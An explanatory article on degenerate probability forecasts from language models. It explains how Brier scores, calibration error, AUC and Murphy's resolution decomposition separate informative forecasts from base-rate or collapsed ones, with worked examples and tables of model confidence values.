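# Degenerate forecasts and resolution in probability predictions from AI systems

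## What a degenerate forecast is

Degenerate forecasts are probability forecasts that take only one value or a few, so they distinguish poorly, or not at all, between events that happen and events that don't. Meteorologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. It matters for AI because researchers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, for probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers to questions about elections, prices and wars.

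If a forecaster answers 30% to each of 200 yes-or-no questions and 60 of them resolve yes, the stated probability matches the observed frequency exactly. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.21, lower than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% throughout. But the answers don't distinguish one question from another, and anyone who knew the overall rate could have given them without reading the questions.

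*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, includes this example. It lists ten rain forecasts for a period in which it rained three times out of ten. Brier wrote that a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another should forecast 30% each time, which would score 0.42. The ten listed forecasts scored 0.19. Brier's scale adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so its scores are double today's, and his 0.42 is the 0.21 above.

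### The basic terms

The base rate is the share of questions in a set that resolve yes, here 60/200 = 0.30. Weather forecasters call a forecast of the long-run rate "climatology".

Let p be the stated probability and o the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over the questions, and lower is better. For the always-30% forecaster it is (60 × 0.7² + 140 × 0.3²)/200 = 0.21. The log score is the average of ln p for events that happened and ln(1 − p) for those that did not, and higher is better. The same forecaster's log score is −0.61. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6 and a forecast of 0% scores negative infinity. For this reason, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, limited every probability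 to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events it puts at 30% should happen. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins (Turtel and colleagues use ten), finds the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. A forecaster that says 50% on all of our 200 questions has an ECE of |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.20.

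AUC is the chance that a random yes question received a higher forecast than a random no question, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1. The always-30% forecaster produces only ties, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving every probability doesn't change AUC. AUC is good for detecting a lack of separation but worse for choosing between two decent forecasters. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, extend an older objection that AUC in effect weighs errors differently for each forecaster.

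Forecast spread is how much the stated probabilities vary from question to question, measured, for example, by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0 for the always-30% forecaster and 0.20 for one that gives 10% on half the questions and 50% on the other half. Spread depends only on the forecasts, so an evaluator can compute it before any question resolves.

### Honest reports from an uninformed forecaster

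A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it states the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores both qualify, but absolute error does not. A forecaster that believes 30% and states p expects an absolute error of 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0, so it expects a better score from stating 0% than from stating 30%.

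For the Brier score the algebra is short. Suppose that the forecaster believes q and states p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

An honest forecaster states the probability it believes, so p = q and the (p − q)² term is zero. The remaining term, q(1 − q), depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster with no evidence beyond the base rate believes 30% on every question, and the best score it can expect is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster has enough evidence to identify 100 questions on which half the events will happen and 100 on which a tenth will. If it states 50% and 10%, its expected score is the average of 0.25 and 0.09, which is 0.17. The second forecaster expects a better score because it has more evidence, which the scoring rule cannot supply to the first.

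So a constant forecast can be honest. Brier intended this, writing that his score encourages a forecaster with no skill to give the climatological probability instead of predicting the more common outcome with certainty every time. If a model answers 30% to everything, the score doesn't show whether it failed to find evidence, found evidence but failed to use it, or had none to find.

On real questions, an informed forecaster can score only slightly better than an uninformed one. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models the text of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without search or market prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast at the base rate had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.210, which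 was within sampling error of the constant forecast. Anyone who compared 0.210 only with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, would have credited the model with some skill. Qwen did not necessarily give constant answers, since a model with some information but poor calibration can get the same score. Distinguishing these two cases requires splitting the Brier score into parts.

### Why a low ECE proves little

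A forecaster that gives the base rate for every question, like the always-30% forecaster, has an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in a related task, in which a model rates its confidence in its own answers. A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can look well calibrated without helping anyone tell which answers are wrong.

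ECE can even get worse when a forecaster becomes more informative. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a predictor that gives 1/2 to each of two cases to show how abruptly ECE can jump. Suppose that one case never happens and the other always does. Forecasts of 50% for both are perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is zero. If the forecasts move slightly towards the truth, to 49% for the first case and 51% for the second, the ECE (calculated separately for each stated value) rises to 0.49. The Brier score improves slightly, and AUC goes from 0.5 to 1.

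*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with many questions whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster that always says 50% has an expected calibration error (ECE) that approaches zero as the number of questions grows. A forecaster that knows and states every true probability has an ECE of at least 1/3, because it never uses the same number twice, so the observed frequency for each number is a single outcome, 0 or 1. Sorting forecasts into wider bins reduces this penalty but does not give the more informed forecaster the better score. Replacing any set of forecasts with its own average leaves binned ECE the same or lowers it, whatever the outcomes were, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin and a constant forecast puts everything into one bin.

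Hartline and colleagues prove this for the other common calibration measures, and then build one that does not reward lying. They still require a calibration measure to approach zero for any calibrated forecaster as the sample grows. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated, so no improvement in measuring calibration will expose the one who always says 30%. The evaluator has to look at something else.

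### The forms of the fault

The table scores six imaginary forecasters on the 200 questions. The first four have some form of the fault, and the last two are for comparison.

| Forecaster | Distinct values | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on everything | 1 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% on everything | 1 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 98% on 60 questions (30 yes), 2% on 140 (30 yes) | 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
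| 20% on 50 (13 yes), 30% on 100 (30 yes), 40% on 50 (17 yes) | 3 | 0.211 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 50% on 100 (50 yes), 10% on 100 (10 yes) | 2 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 200 different values from 10% to 50%, in random order | 200 | about 0.22 | about 0.1 | about 0.50 |

Giving every question the same probability, near the base rate, is the hardest form of degenerate forecast to notice because it passes calibration checks. Xu et al. (2026) mention in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that under some training set-ups, rewards that depend only on the final outcome may encourage a model to fall back on the base rate.

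A constant 50% forecast is easier to detect than a constant base-rate forecast. With a base rate of 30%, its Brier score is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 higher, and its ECE is also higher. If the question set is balanced, 50% is the base rate and the two forecasts are identical.

Forecasts that take only two values, near 0 and 1, have also collapsed, even though their spread is very large. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and treats such extremes as a likely sign that the model is not searching and reasoning properly. Brier wrote that a human forecaster who puts down "only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them is fooling nobody but himself. The forecaster in the table has some ability to rank the questions, with an AUC of 0.64. Replacing its 98% with 50%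 and its 2% with 21% would lower its Brier score to 0.193, which is better than the constant's. But its forecasts cannot be used to distinguish among the 140 questions that all received 2%.

In the last form, the forecaster uses only a few round numbers. Rounding by itself is often harmless, but the forecaster in the table separates the questions only slightly. The events it gives 20%, 30% and 40% happen 26%, 30% and 34% of the time.

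The last two rows of the table show that counting a forecaster's distinct values is not enough to tell whether its forecasts are degenerate. The forecaster with two values has the best Brier score and the best AUC in the table, because it assigns those values to groups of questions that turn out differently. The 200 values of the other forecaster bear no relation to the outcomes, so their variation increases its error by an amount equal to their variance (0.21 + 0.013). For a forecaster to have resolution, according to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather forecasting specialists, the distribution of outcomes after forecast "A" must differ from the distribution after forecast "B". A forecaster can meet this test even when its stated probabilities are wrong.

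### Other things that vary

Forecast spread is easy to confuse with the width of a single predictive distribution, partly because people use the word "sharpness" for both. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) deals with quantities such as wind speed, where each forecast is a whole distribution, and uses "sharpness" to mean how concentrated that distribution is. In the paper's simulation, the state of the weather changes 10,000 times. An ideal forecaster shifts its distribution each time to follow the weather, with a variance of 1, while a climatological forecaster issues the same distribution every time, with a variance of 2. Both pass the standard calibration check for such forecasts, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the stated distributions.

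In that simulation, the forecaster that never changes its answer also has the wider distribution. This need not hold for yes-or-no questions, where a stated probability p fixes the variance of the forecast at p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. A forecaster that says 2% to every question therefore issues very narrow distributions, even though its forecasts don't vary across questions.

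Forecasts can also vary between repeated answers to the same question. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may answer 20% on one attempt and 40% on the next. Turtel and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 965 questions, which gave them 4,825 forecasts. If a model's five answers to every question were 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, a histogram of all its forecasts would show five values with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, even though its average answer to each question would be 30%. The variance of all forecasts equals the variance of the question averages plus the average variance within a question, and in this example the question averages don't vary at all. The model distinguishes between questions no better than a forecaster that always answers 30%, and its Brier score is a little worse, 0.215 against 0.210. Turtel and colleagues also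 fit a statistical model that divides differences in Brier score among bias, information and noise, so that variation unrelated to outcomes is not mistaken for knowledge.

### Who is harmed

Degenerate forecasts don't harm users who need only a total. An insurer that wants to know the total number of claims can add up 200 forecasts of 30% and get the correct answer, 60. The forecasts do harm people who must treat one question differently from another. These people may not expect the harm because, as Li and colleagues point out, users tend to trust numbers that look calibrated more than they should.

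The harm is clearest for people who rank risks. Suppose the 200 questions are about possible failures in a power grid, and inspectors have time to check 20. If every forecast is 30%, the inspectors can't rank the failures, and any 20 they choose will include six real ones on average. With the forecaster that says 50% or 10%, they could choose 20 rated at 50% and find ten on average.

If the forecast is always the same, a user who acts only when the probability exceeds a threshold makes the same decision in every case. Weather forecasters study this by comparing the cost of precautions with the loss they prevent. If protection costs 2 and an unprotected event costs 10, protecting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 20%. A user of the always-30% forecaster protects 200 times, at a cost of 400. A user of the 50%-or-10% forecaster spends 200 on protecting 100 times and loses 100 on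 ten unprotected events, for a total of 300. If protection cost 4 instead, the first user would never protect and would lose 600, while the second user's total would be 500.

Bettors fare even worse, because a constant forecast makes them see profitable bets where there are none. Suppose a market sells 200 contracts that each pay a dollar if an event happens, and correctly prices half of them at 50 cents and half at 10 cents. A bettor who gives every event a 30% chance will buy all the 10-cent contracts and sell all the 50-cent ones, expecting to make 20 cents on each, but the true expected profit is zero before fees.

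## Splitting the Brier score to find resolution

A Brier score of about 0.21 on the 200 questions can come from a forecaster that knows only the base rate, or from one that knows a good deal more and states it badly. In 1973 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that tells the two apart:

Brier score = uncertainty term + calibration penalty − resolution.

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. The calibration penalty measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution has a minus sign because it lowers the score.

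### Deriving the identity

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert calls Murphy's derivation lengthy and offers a much simpler one. The derivation below reuses the algebra for the expected score of a forecaster that believes q and states p.

We group the questions by the exact probability the forecaster gave. For group k, let pₖ be the stated probability, fₖ the share of the group's questions that resolved yes, and wₖ the group's share of all questions. Let b be the base rate.

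Within group k, a share fₖ of the questions have a squared error of (1 − pₖ)² and the rest have a squared error of pₖ². The average for the group is

fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) is the error that would remain if the forecaster had stated the group's observed frequency exactly. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ).

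The first sum is the calibration penalty. The second still mixes the difficulty of the questions with the forecaster's ability to sort them, and two facts separate these. The group frequencies average out to the base rate, so Σ wₖfₖ = b. And a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² = Σ wₖfₖ² − b². Therefore

Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b − Σ wₖfₖ² = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)².

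Substituting this into the Brier score gives Murphy's identity:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)².

The last sum is resolution, the variance of the observed frequencies across groups. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe call it the "variance of conditional means" in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. The stated probabilities determine the groups but don't appear in the sum. Resolution is zero when every group has the same frequency of yes, and it reaches its maximum, b(1 − b), when every group resolves entirely yes or entirely no.

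Siegert interprets the split more practically, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group and scoring the corrected forecasts. The calibration penalty is how much this correction lowers the Brier score. Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast at the base rate, so it measures how useful the same groups would be with corrected probabilities.

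The identity is exact only when forecasts are grouped by their stated values. Stephenson and colleagues show that sorting forecasts into bins adds two more terms. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a forecaster that never repeats a value has one question in each group. Every fₖ is then 0 or 1, so resolution equals the uncertainty term however bad the forecasts are. The examples in this section avoid both problems by using few values, and they treat the observed frequencies as free of sampling error.

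### Skill against the base rate

The uncertainty term is also the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate, which makes it a natural yardstick. The skill score is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on that constant:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [b(1 − b)] = (resolution − calibration penalty) / uncertainty term.

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for the constant base-rate forecast. The second form of the equation shows that skill is positive only when resolution exceeds the calibration penalty.

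Siegert splits the Brier score of 27 real yearly forecasts of whether the coming European summer would be warmer than the last one. It was warmer 16 times, so the uncertainty term is 0.241. The Brier score was 0.139, a skill of about 0.42. With the forecasts in five bins, resolution was 0.125 and the calibration penalty was about 0.023. The forecasts achieved roughly half of the possible resolution and lost little of it to miscalibration. These figures are rough because there were only 27 forecasts.

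On the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used, the Claude models' scores correspond to a skill of 0.11 to 0.15, and Qwen's to 0.03. Ignoring sampling error, Qwen's score implies that its resolution exceeded its calibration penalty by 0.006. Its resolution could be 0.006 with perfect calibration, or 0.060 with a penalty of 0.054. In the first case, the model can barely distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, while in the second it can do so better but its probabilities need correcting.

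Resolution also has a simple relation to forecast spread. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, pₖ = fₖ in every group, so the average forecast equals the base rate and

resolution = Σ wₖ(pₖ − b)² = variance of the forecasts.

When a forecaster is calibrated, any increase in the variance of its forecasts lowers its Brier score by the same amount. An evaluator can measure resolution from the forecasts alone only in this case, because the variance of uncalibrated forecasts can be far larger than their resolution.

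### Five forecasters on the same questions

Five forecasters answer the 200 questions, of which 60 resolve yes:

- Forecaster A always says 30%.
- Forecaster B always says 50%.
- Forecaster C says 10% on 120 questions, of which 12 resolve yes, and 60% on the other 80, of which 48 resolve yes.
- Forecaster D uses ten values, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, on 20 questions each. Six of the 20 resolve yes at every value.
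- Forecaster E sorts the questions into the same two groups as C, but says 2% where C says 10% and 98% where C says 60%.

| Forecaster | Distinct values | Variance of forecasts | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2500 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.0600 | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.1500 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
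| D | 10 | 0.0825 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3325 | −0.58 | 0.50 |
| E | 2 | 0.2212 | 0.0616 | 0.0600 | 0.2116 | −0.01 | 0.79 |

The outcome frequency is 0.20 below the base rate in the group of 120 questions and 0.30 above it in the group of 80, so C's resolution is 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.060. Because C is calibrated, the variance of its forecasts is also 0.060, and its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

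D has no resolution, even though its forecasts have five times as many distinct values as C's and are more spread out. A question that D forecasts at 95% is no more likely to resolve yes than one it forecasts at 5%. D's Brier score is the worst of the five, and its calibration penalty has two parts. The gap between its average forecast of 50% and the base rate of 30% adds 0.20² = 0.04, and the variance of its forecasts adds the remaining 0.0825.

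Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, gives a general reason why additional forecast values can fail to add resolution. One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if someone who saw only the first's forecasts could imitate the second's, with the same statistical relation to the outcomes, by merging groups, relabelling them or adding random choices. Bröcker proves that the second forecaster then never has higher resolution than the first. Anyone can imitate D by rolling a ten-sided die for each question, without reading it. A is therefore sufficient for D, so D can't have more resolution than A, which has none. Nobody can imitate C from A's forecasts, because that would require some knowledge of which 80 questions to pick.

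Extra values do raise resolution when they separate questions that turn out differently. Suppose a better-informed version of C split its 80 questions into two groups of 40, one with 32 yes outcomes and one with 16, and forecast 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. Resolution would rise from 0.060 to 0.076. If each group had 24 yes outcomes instead, resolution would stay at 0.060 whatever probabilities the forecaster gave them.

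E distinguishes between the questions as well as C does, so the two have identical resolution. But E's forecasts are too extreme, and the resulting calibration penalty, 0.0616, slightly exceeds its resolution. Most of the penalty comes from the 80 questions at 98%, only 60% of which resolve yes. These contribute 0.4 × 0.38² = 0.058, against 0.004 from the 120 questions at 2%. As a result, the Brier score ranks E just below A, whose forecasts don't distinguish between questions.

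Whether A or E is more useful depends on how the user applies the forecasts. The power-grid inspectors would find 12 failures on average if they used their 20 checks on E's 98% forecasts, compared with six using A's. But a user who takes E's probabilities literally may do worse than one who relies on A's. If protection costs 8 and an unprotected event costs 10, protecting is worthwhile when the event's probability is above 80%. A user of E's forecasts spends 640 to protect 80 times and loses 120 on the 12 events that E put at 2%, a total of 760. A user of A's forecasts never protects and loses 600.

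For diagnosis, though, the two terms distinguish problems that the total score combines. Low resolution means that the forecaster failed to separate the questions, and recalibrating its probabilities won't fix that. If resolution is high but the calibration penalty is large, the forecaster separated the questions but gave them the wrong probabilities. For example, replacing E's 2% with 10% and its 98% with 60% turns its forecasts into C's.

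### Direction, and what AUC adds

Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups, regardless of which group received the higher forecast. Prati and Johari give the extreme case, a forecaster that assigns 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that doesn't. On the 200 questions, its resolution is 0.21, the maximum. Its calibration penalty is 1, and its Brier score is also 1, the worst possible. A milder example is C with its two forecasts swapped, so that it assigns 60% to the 120 questions and 10% to the 80. Its resolution remains 0.060, but its calibration penalty rises from 0 to 0.25 and its Brier score rises to 0.40.

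Giving an inverted forecaster full resolution makes some sense, because anyone who knew about the inversion could reverse the forecasts and use them. But an evaluator who reports resolution alone would rank the inverted forecaster equal to an excellent one. AUC reveals the inversion, because the perfectly inverted forecaster gave every no question a higher forecast than every yes question and so has an AUC of 0. C has an AUC of 0.79, which falls to 0.21 when its numbers are swapped.

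Like resolution, AUC is unaffected by calibration, so C and E tie on both measures. AUC also detects inversions, but there are two reasons it doesn't do everything resolution does.

AUC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, so it can fail to capture other information in them. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 50 questions, of which 5 resolve yes, 30% to 100 questions, of which 50 resolve yes, and 40% to 50 questions, of which 5 resolve yes. Half the events in the 30% group happen, compared with a tenth in the other two groups, and resolution is 0.04. But the 30% group is correctly ranked above the 20% group and wrongly ranked below the 40% group. These effects cancel, so AUC is 0.50, the same as for a constant forecast.

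AUC also ignores the base rate, which limits how useful a forecaster can be. Suppose C faces the same 60 yes questions but ten times as many no questions, 1,400 in all, and sorts each kind as well as before. It still puts 48 of the 60 yes questions in its upper group and the same proportion of the no questions in its lower one, so AUC stays at 0.79. But the base rate has fallen to 4%, and only 13% of the events in the upper group now happen. Resolution drops from 0.060 to 0.0027. As a share of the uncertainty term, which is the skill C would have after correcting its probabilities, it falls from 29% to 7%. An AUC that indicates useful forecasts on a balanced set of questions may therefore indicate much less useful ones on rare events.

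Because they object to AUC, Delong and Wüthrich prefer Murphy's terms for choosing between forecasters. AUC is still worth reporting next to resolution as a check on direction. Alternatively, the evaluator can build direction into resolution itself, using a version that Prati and Johari describe. It fits the best non-decreasing curve to the outcomes, so that a higher forecast never has a lower fitted frequency, and uses the fitted frequencies in place of the group frequencies. For the swapped version of C, the best such curve is a flat line at 30%, so its resolution by this measure is zero and the calibration penalty accounts for the whole difference. However, this measure gives less credit for real information when the forecasts are out of order. The resolution of the forecaster whose middle value marked out the likely events falls from 0.04 to 0.013.

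### The log score and mutual information

Bröcker extends Murphy's identity from squared error to other proper scoring rules. The general version uses the divergence between a stated probability p and the true probability q, which is the expected loss from stating p minus the expected loss from stating q. For the Brier score, this is (p − q)². The calibration penalty is the average divergence between stated probabilities and group frequencies, resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the group frequencies, and the uncertainty term is the loss from always forecasting the base rate.

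For the log score it is convenient to reverse the sign, so that lower is better, and call the result log loss. The uncertainty term becomes the entropy of the base rate, −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b), which is 0.611 when b is 0.30. Resolution becomes

Σ wₖ[fₖ ln(fₖ/b) + (1 − fₖ) ln((1 − fₖ)/(1 − b))].

This quantity is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which is the average amount by which learning the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Replacing b with pₖ in the formula gives the calibration penalty. Weijs, van Nooijen and van de Giesen (2010) set out this version in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* and call its terms the "information–theoretical twins" of Murphy's.

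| Forecaster | Calibration penalty (log) | Mutual information | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.082 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C | 0 | 0.147 | 0.464 |
| D | 0.355 | 0 | 0.966 |
| E | 0.412 | 0.147 | 0.876 |

Dividing by ln 2 converts these figures to bits. C's forecasts supply 0.21 bits per question, out of a possible 0.88 for a perfect forecaster. A, B and D supply none, so both scoring rules give zero resolution to the same three of the five forecasters. Any strictly proper rule would do the same, because its resolution is zero only if the event frequency is the same in every group.

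E is nearly as good as A and clearly better than B by the Brier score, but much worse than both by log loss. It makes 44 confident mistakes, giving 2% to 12 events that happen and 98% to 32 events that don't. Each mistake has a log loss of 3.9, and together they account for almost all of E's log loss. Bröcker warns that we can't say in general how a score will rank miscalibrated forecasters, because poor calibration in one can outweigh poor resolution in another. E has the same resolution as C under either rule, so comparing resolution and the calibration penalty separately avoids some of this problem.

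Even when forecasters are calibrated, comparing their resolution can give different results under the Brier and log scores. Suppose forecaster F gives 0% on 40 questions, none of which resolve yes, and 37.5% on 160 questions, 60 of which resolve yes. Forecaster G gives 15% on 100 questions, 15 of which resolve yes, and 45% on another 100, 45 of which resolve yes. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier resolution of 0.0225, but F's mutual information is 0.082 and G's is 0.055. F gets more credit under the log score for giving 0% to 40 events that did not happen.

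When the group frequencies are fairly close to the base rate, mutual information is approximately the Brier resolution divided by 2b(1 − b). This gives 0.143 for C, near the true 0.147, and 0.054 for G, which is also close to the true value. The approximation fails for F because one of its groups has a frequency of zero. So in practice, the choice of scoring rule matters most for forecasters that give probabilities near 0 or 1, whether or not those probabilities are justified.

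### Extending the split to other loss functions

Bröcker credits DeGroot and Fienberg with deriving the split for any proper score on yes-or-no events in 1982, and extends it to events with more than two possible outcomes. Pohle, in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), generalises it further to predictions of a single number, such as an average, and describes resolution as the part of the uncertainty that the forecasts explain. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) covers the corresponding split of a widely used score for forecasts that are whole distributions, such as a distribution over temperatures.

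The 2026 extension by Delong and Wüthrich concerns the large family of losses known as Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function φ, and the loss from predicting x when the outcome is y is

L(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error, and φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives log loss for yes-or-no events. Earlier versions of the split defined resolution as the difference between two average losses, each computed from the outcomes. Delong and Wüthrich prove that for every Bregman divergence this difference equals the average of L(fₖ, b), the loss from predicting the base rate when the "outcome" is the group's frequency. The calibration penalty is the average of L(fₖ, pₖ). Both formulas depend on individual outcomes only through the group frequencies. For squared error, the two formulas are the sums in Murphy's identity. The result also covers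 outcomes that aren't yes or no, such as the size of insurance claims.

The same split holds for the simplest losses in the family. For yes-or-no events, each of these is the loss of a user who acts whenever the forecast exceeds a fixed threshold θ. The user loses θ by acting when the event doesn't happen and 1 − θ by failing to act when it does. Every other loss in the family is a weighted total of these. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, and log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

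This explains why the two rules rank F and G differently. A user with a threshold of 10% who relies on the constant forecast of 30% acts every time, at an average loss of 0.07 per question. G's forecasts of 15% and 45% are both above the threshold, so they lead to the same actions and the same loss. With F's forecasts, the user does not act on 40 of the questions, which reduces the loss to 0.05. F's resolution at this threshold is therefore 0.02, and G's is zero. At a threshold of 40%, F's forecasts never reach the threshold, so the loss is 0.18, the same as with the constant forecast, while G's forecasts reduce it to 0.155. A set of forecasts with high overall resolution can still be degenerate for a particular user if all of its values fall on the same side of that user's threshold.

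## Counting distinct values and measuring clustering

Evaluators can't calculate resolution or AUC until the questions resolve, which may take months. A simpler check, which they can do as soon as the forecasts arrive, is to list every value the forecaster used and count how often each one occurs.

### The table of values

The table should hold the model's answers as it wrote them, with one entry for each rollout (a single sampled response). Rounding or averaging first would change the counts. For example, if a model only ever answers 20% or 30%, averaging five rollouts per question can make it appear to use six values: 20%, 22%, 24%, 26%, 28% and 30%.

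Five numbers summarise the table:

- the distinct-value count, which is the number of different probabilities the forecaster used
- the share of forecasts at the most common value
- the share at the three most common values together
- the share on multiples of five, which would be about 21% if all 101 whole percentages were equally common
- the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the forecasts are spread over the values.

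If sᵥ is the share of forecasts at value v, the entropy is

H = −Σ sᵥ log₂ sᵥ.

Entropy is given here in bits. A forecaster that always gives the same probability has an entropy of 0, and one that uses n values equally often has an entropy of log₂ n, which is 6.66 bits for all 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%. Some papers use the natural logarithm instead, including *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which measures the entropy of repeated answers to a single question.

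Forecaster C from the previous section gives 10% on 120 of the 200 questions and 60% on the other 80, so its entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits. Forecaster D uses ten values, each on 20 questions, so its entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 2 | 10 |
| Share at the most common value | 60% | 10% (ten values tie) |
| Share at the top three values | 100% | 30% |
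| Share on multiples of five | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0 |

The mutual information between forecasts and outcomes can't exceed the entropy of the forecasts, so forecasts with entropy close to zero carry almost no information about outcomes. Forecasts with high entropy may also carry little or none. D's forecasts have an entropy of 3.32 bits per question but carry no information about outcomes, while C's have an entropy of 0.97 bits and carry 0.21 bits of information.

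Excellent forecasts can have fairly low entropy. A perfect forecaster would give 100% to the 60 questions that resolve yes and 0% to the rest, for an entropy of only 0.88 bits. The table of values can therefore prove collapse only when nearly all the forecasts are at one value. Otherwise, the evaluator can use it to decide which forecasts to examine further.

The distinct-value count also tends to rise with the number of questions, because rare values have more chances to appear. Comparisons between forecasters should use the same questions and the same number of rollouts.

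### Confidence reports from six models

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) made tables of this kind for six language models. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The test questions were 1,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K; and 817 items from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Dai and Wang set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

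These numbers are a model's confidence in its answers to test questions, not forecasts of events. The "outcome" is whether the answer was right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy.

| Model | Most common value (share) | Top three | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at most common value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 81% | 85% | 0.88 |
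| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 76% | 79% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 79% | 83% | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 72% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 78% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 68% | 71% | 0.74 |

The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of the answers. Between 89% and 97% of the answers were multiples of five. Entropy ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits.

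All six models were overconfident at the confidence value they reported most often, by 10 to 29 percentage points. Their accuracy at that value was only one to four points above their overall accuracy. When Gemini reported a confidence of 100, it was right 79% of the time, against 78% overall, so a user learned almost nothing from the number.

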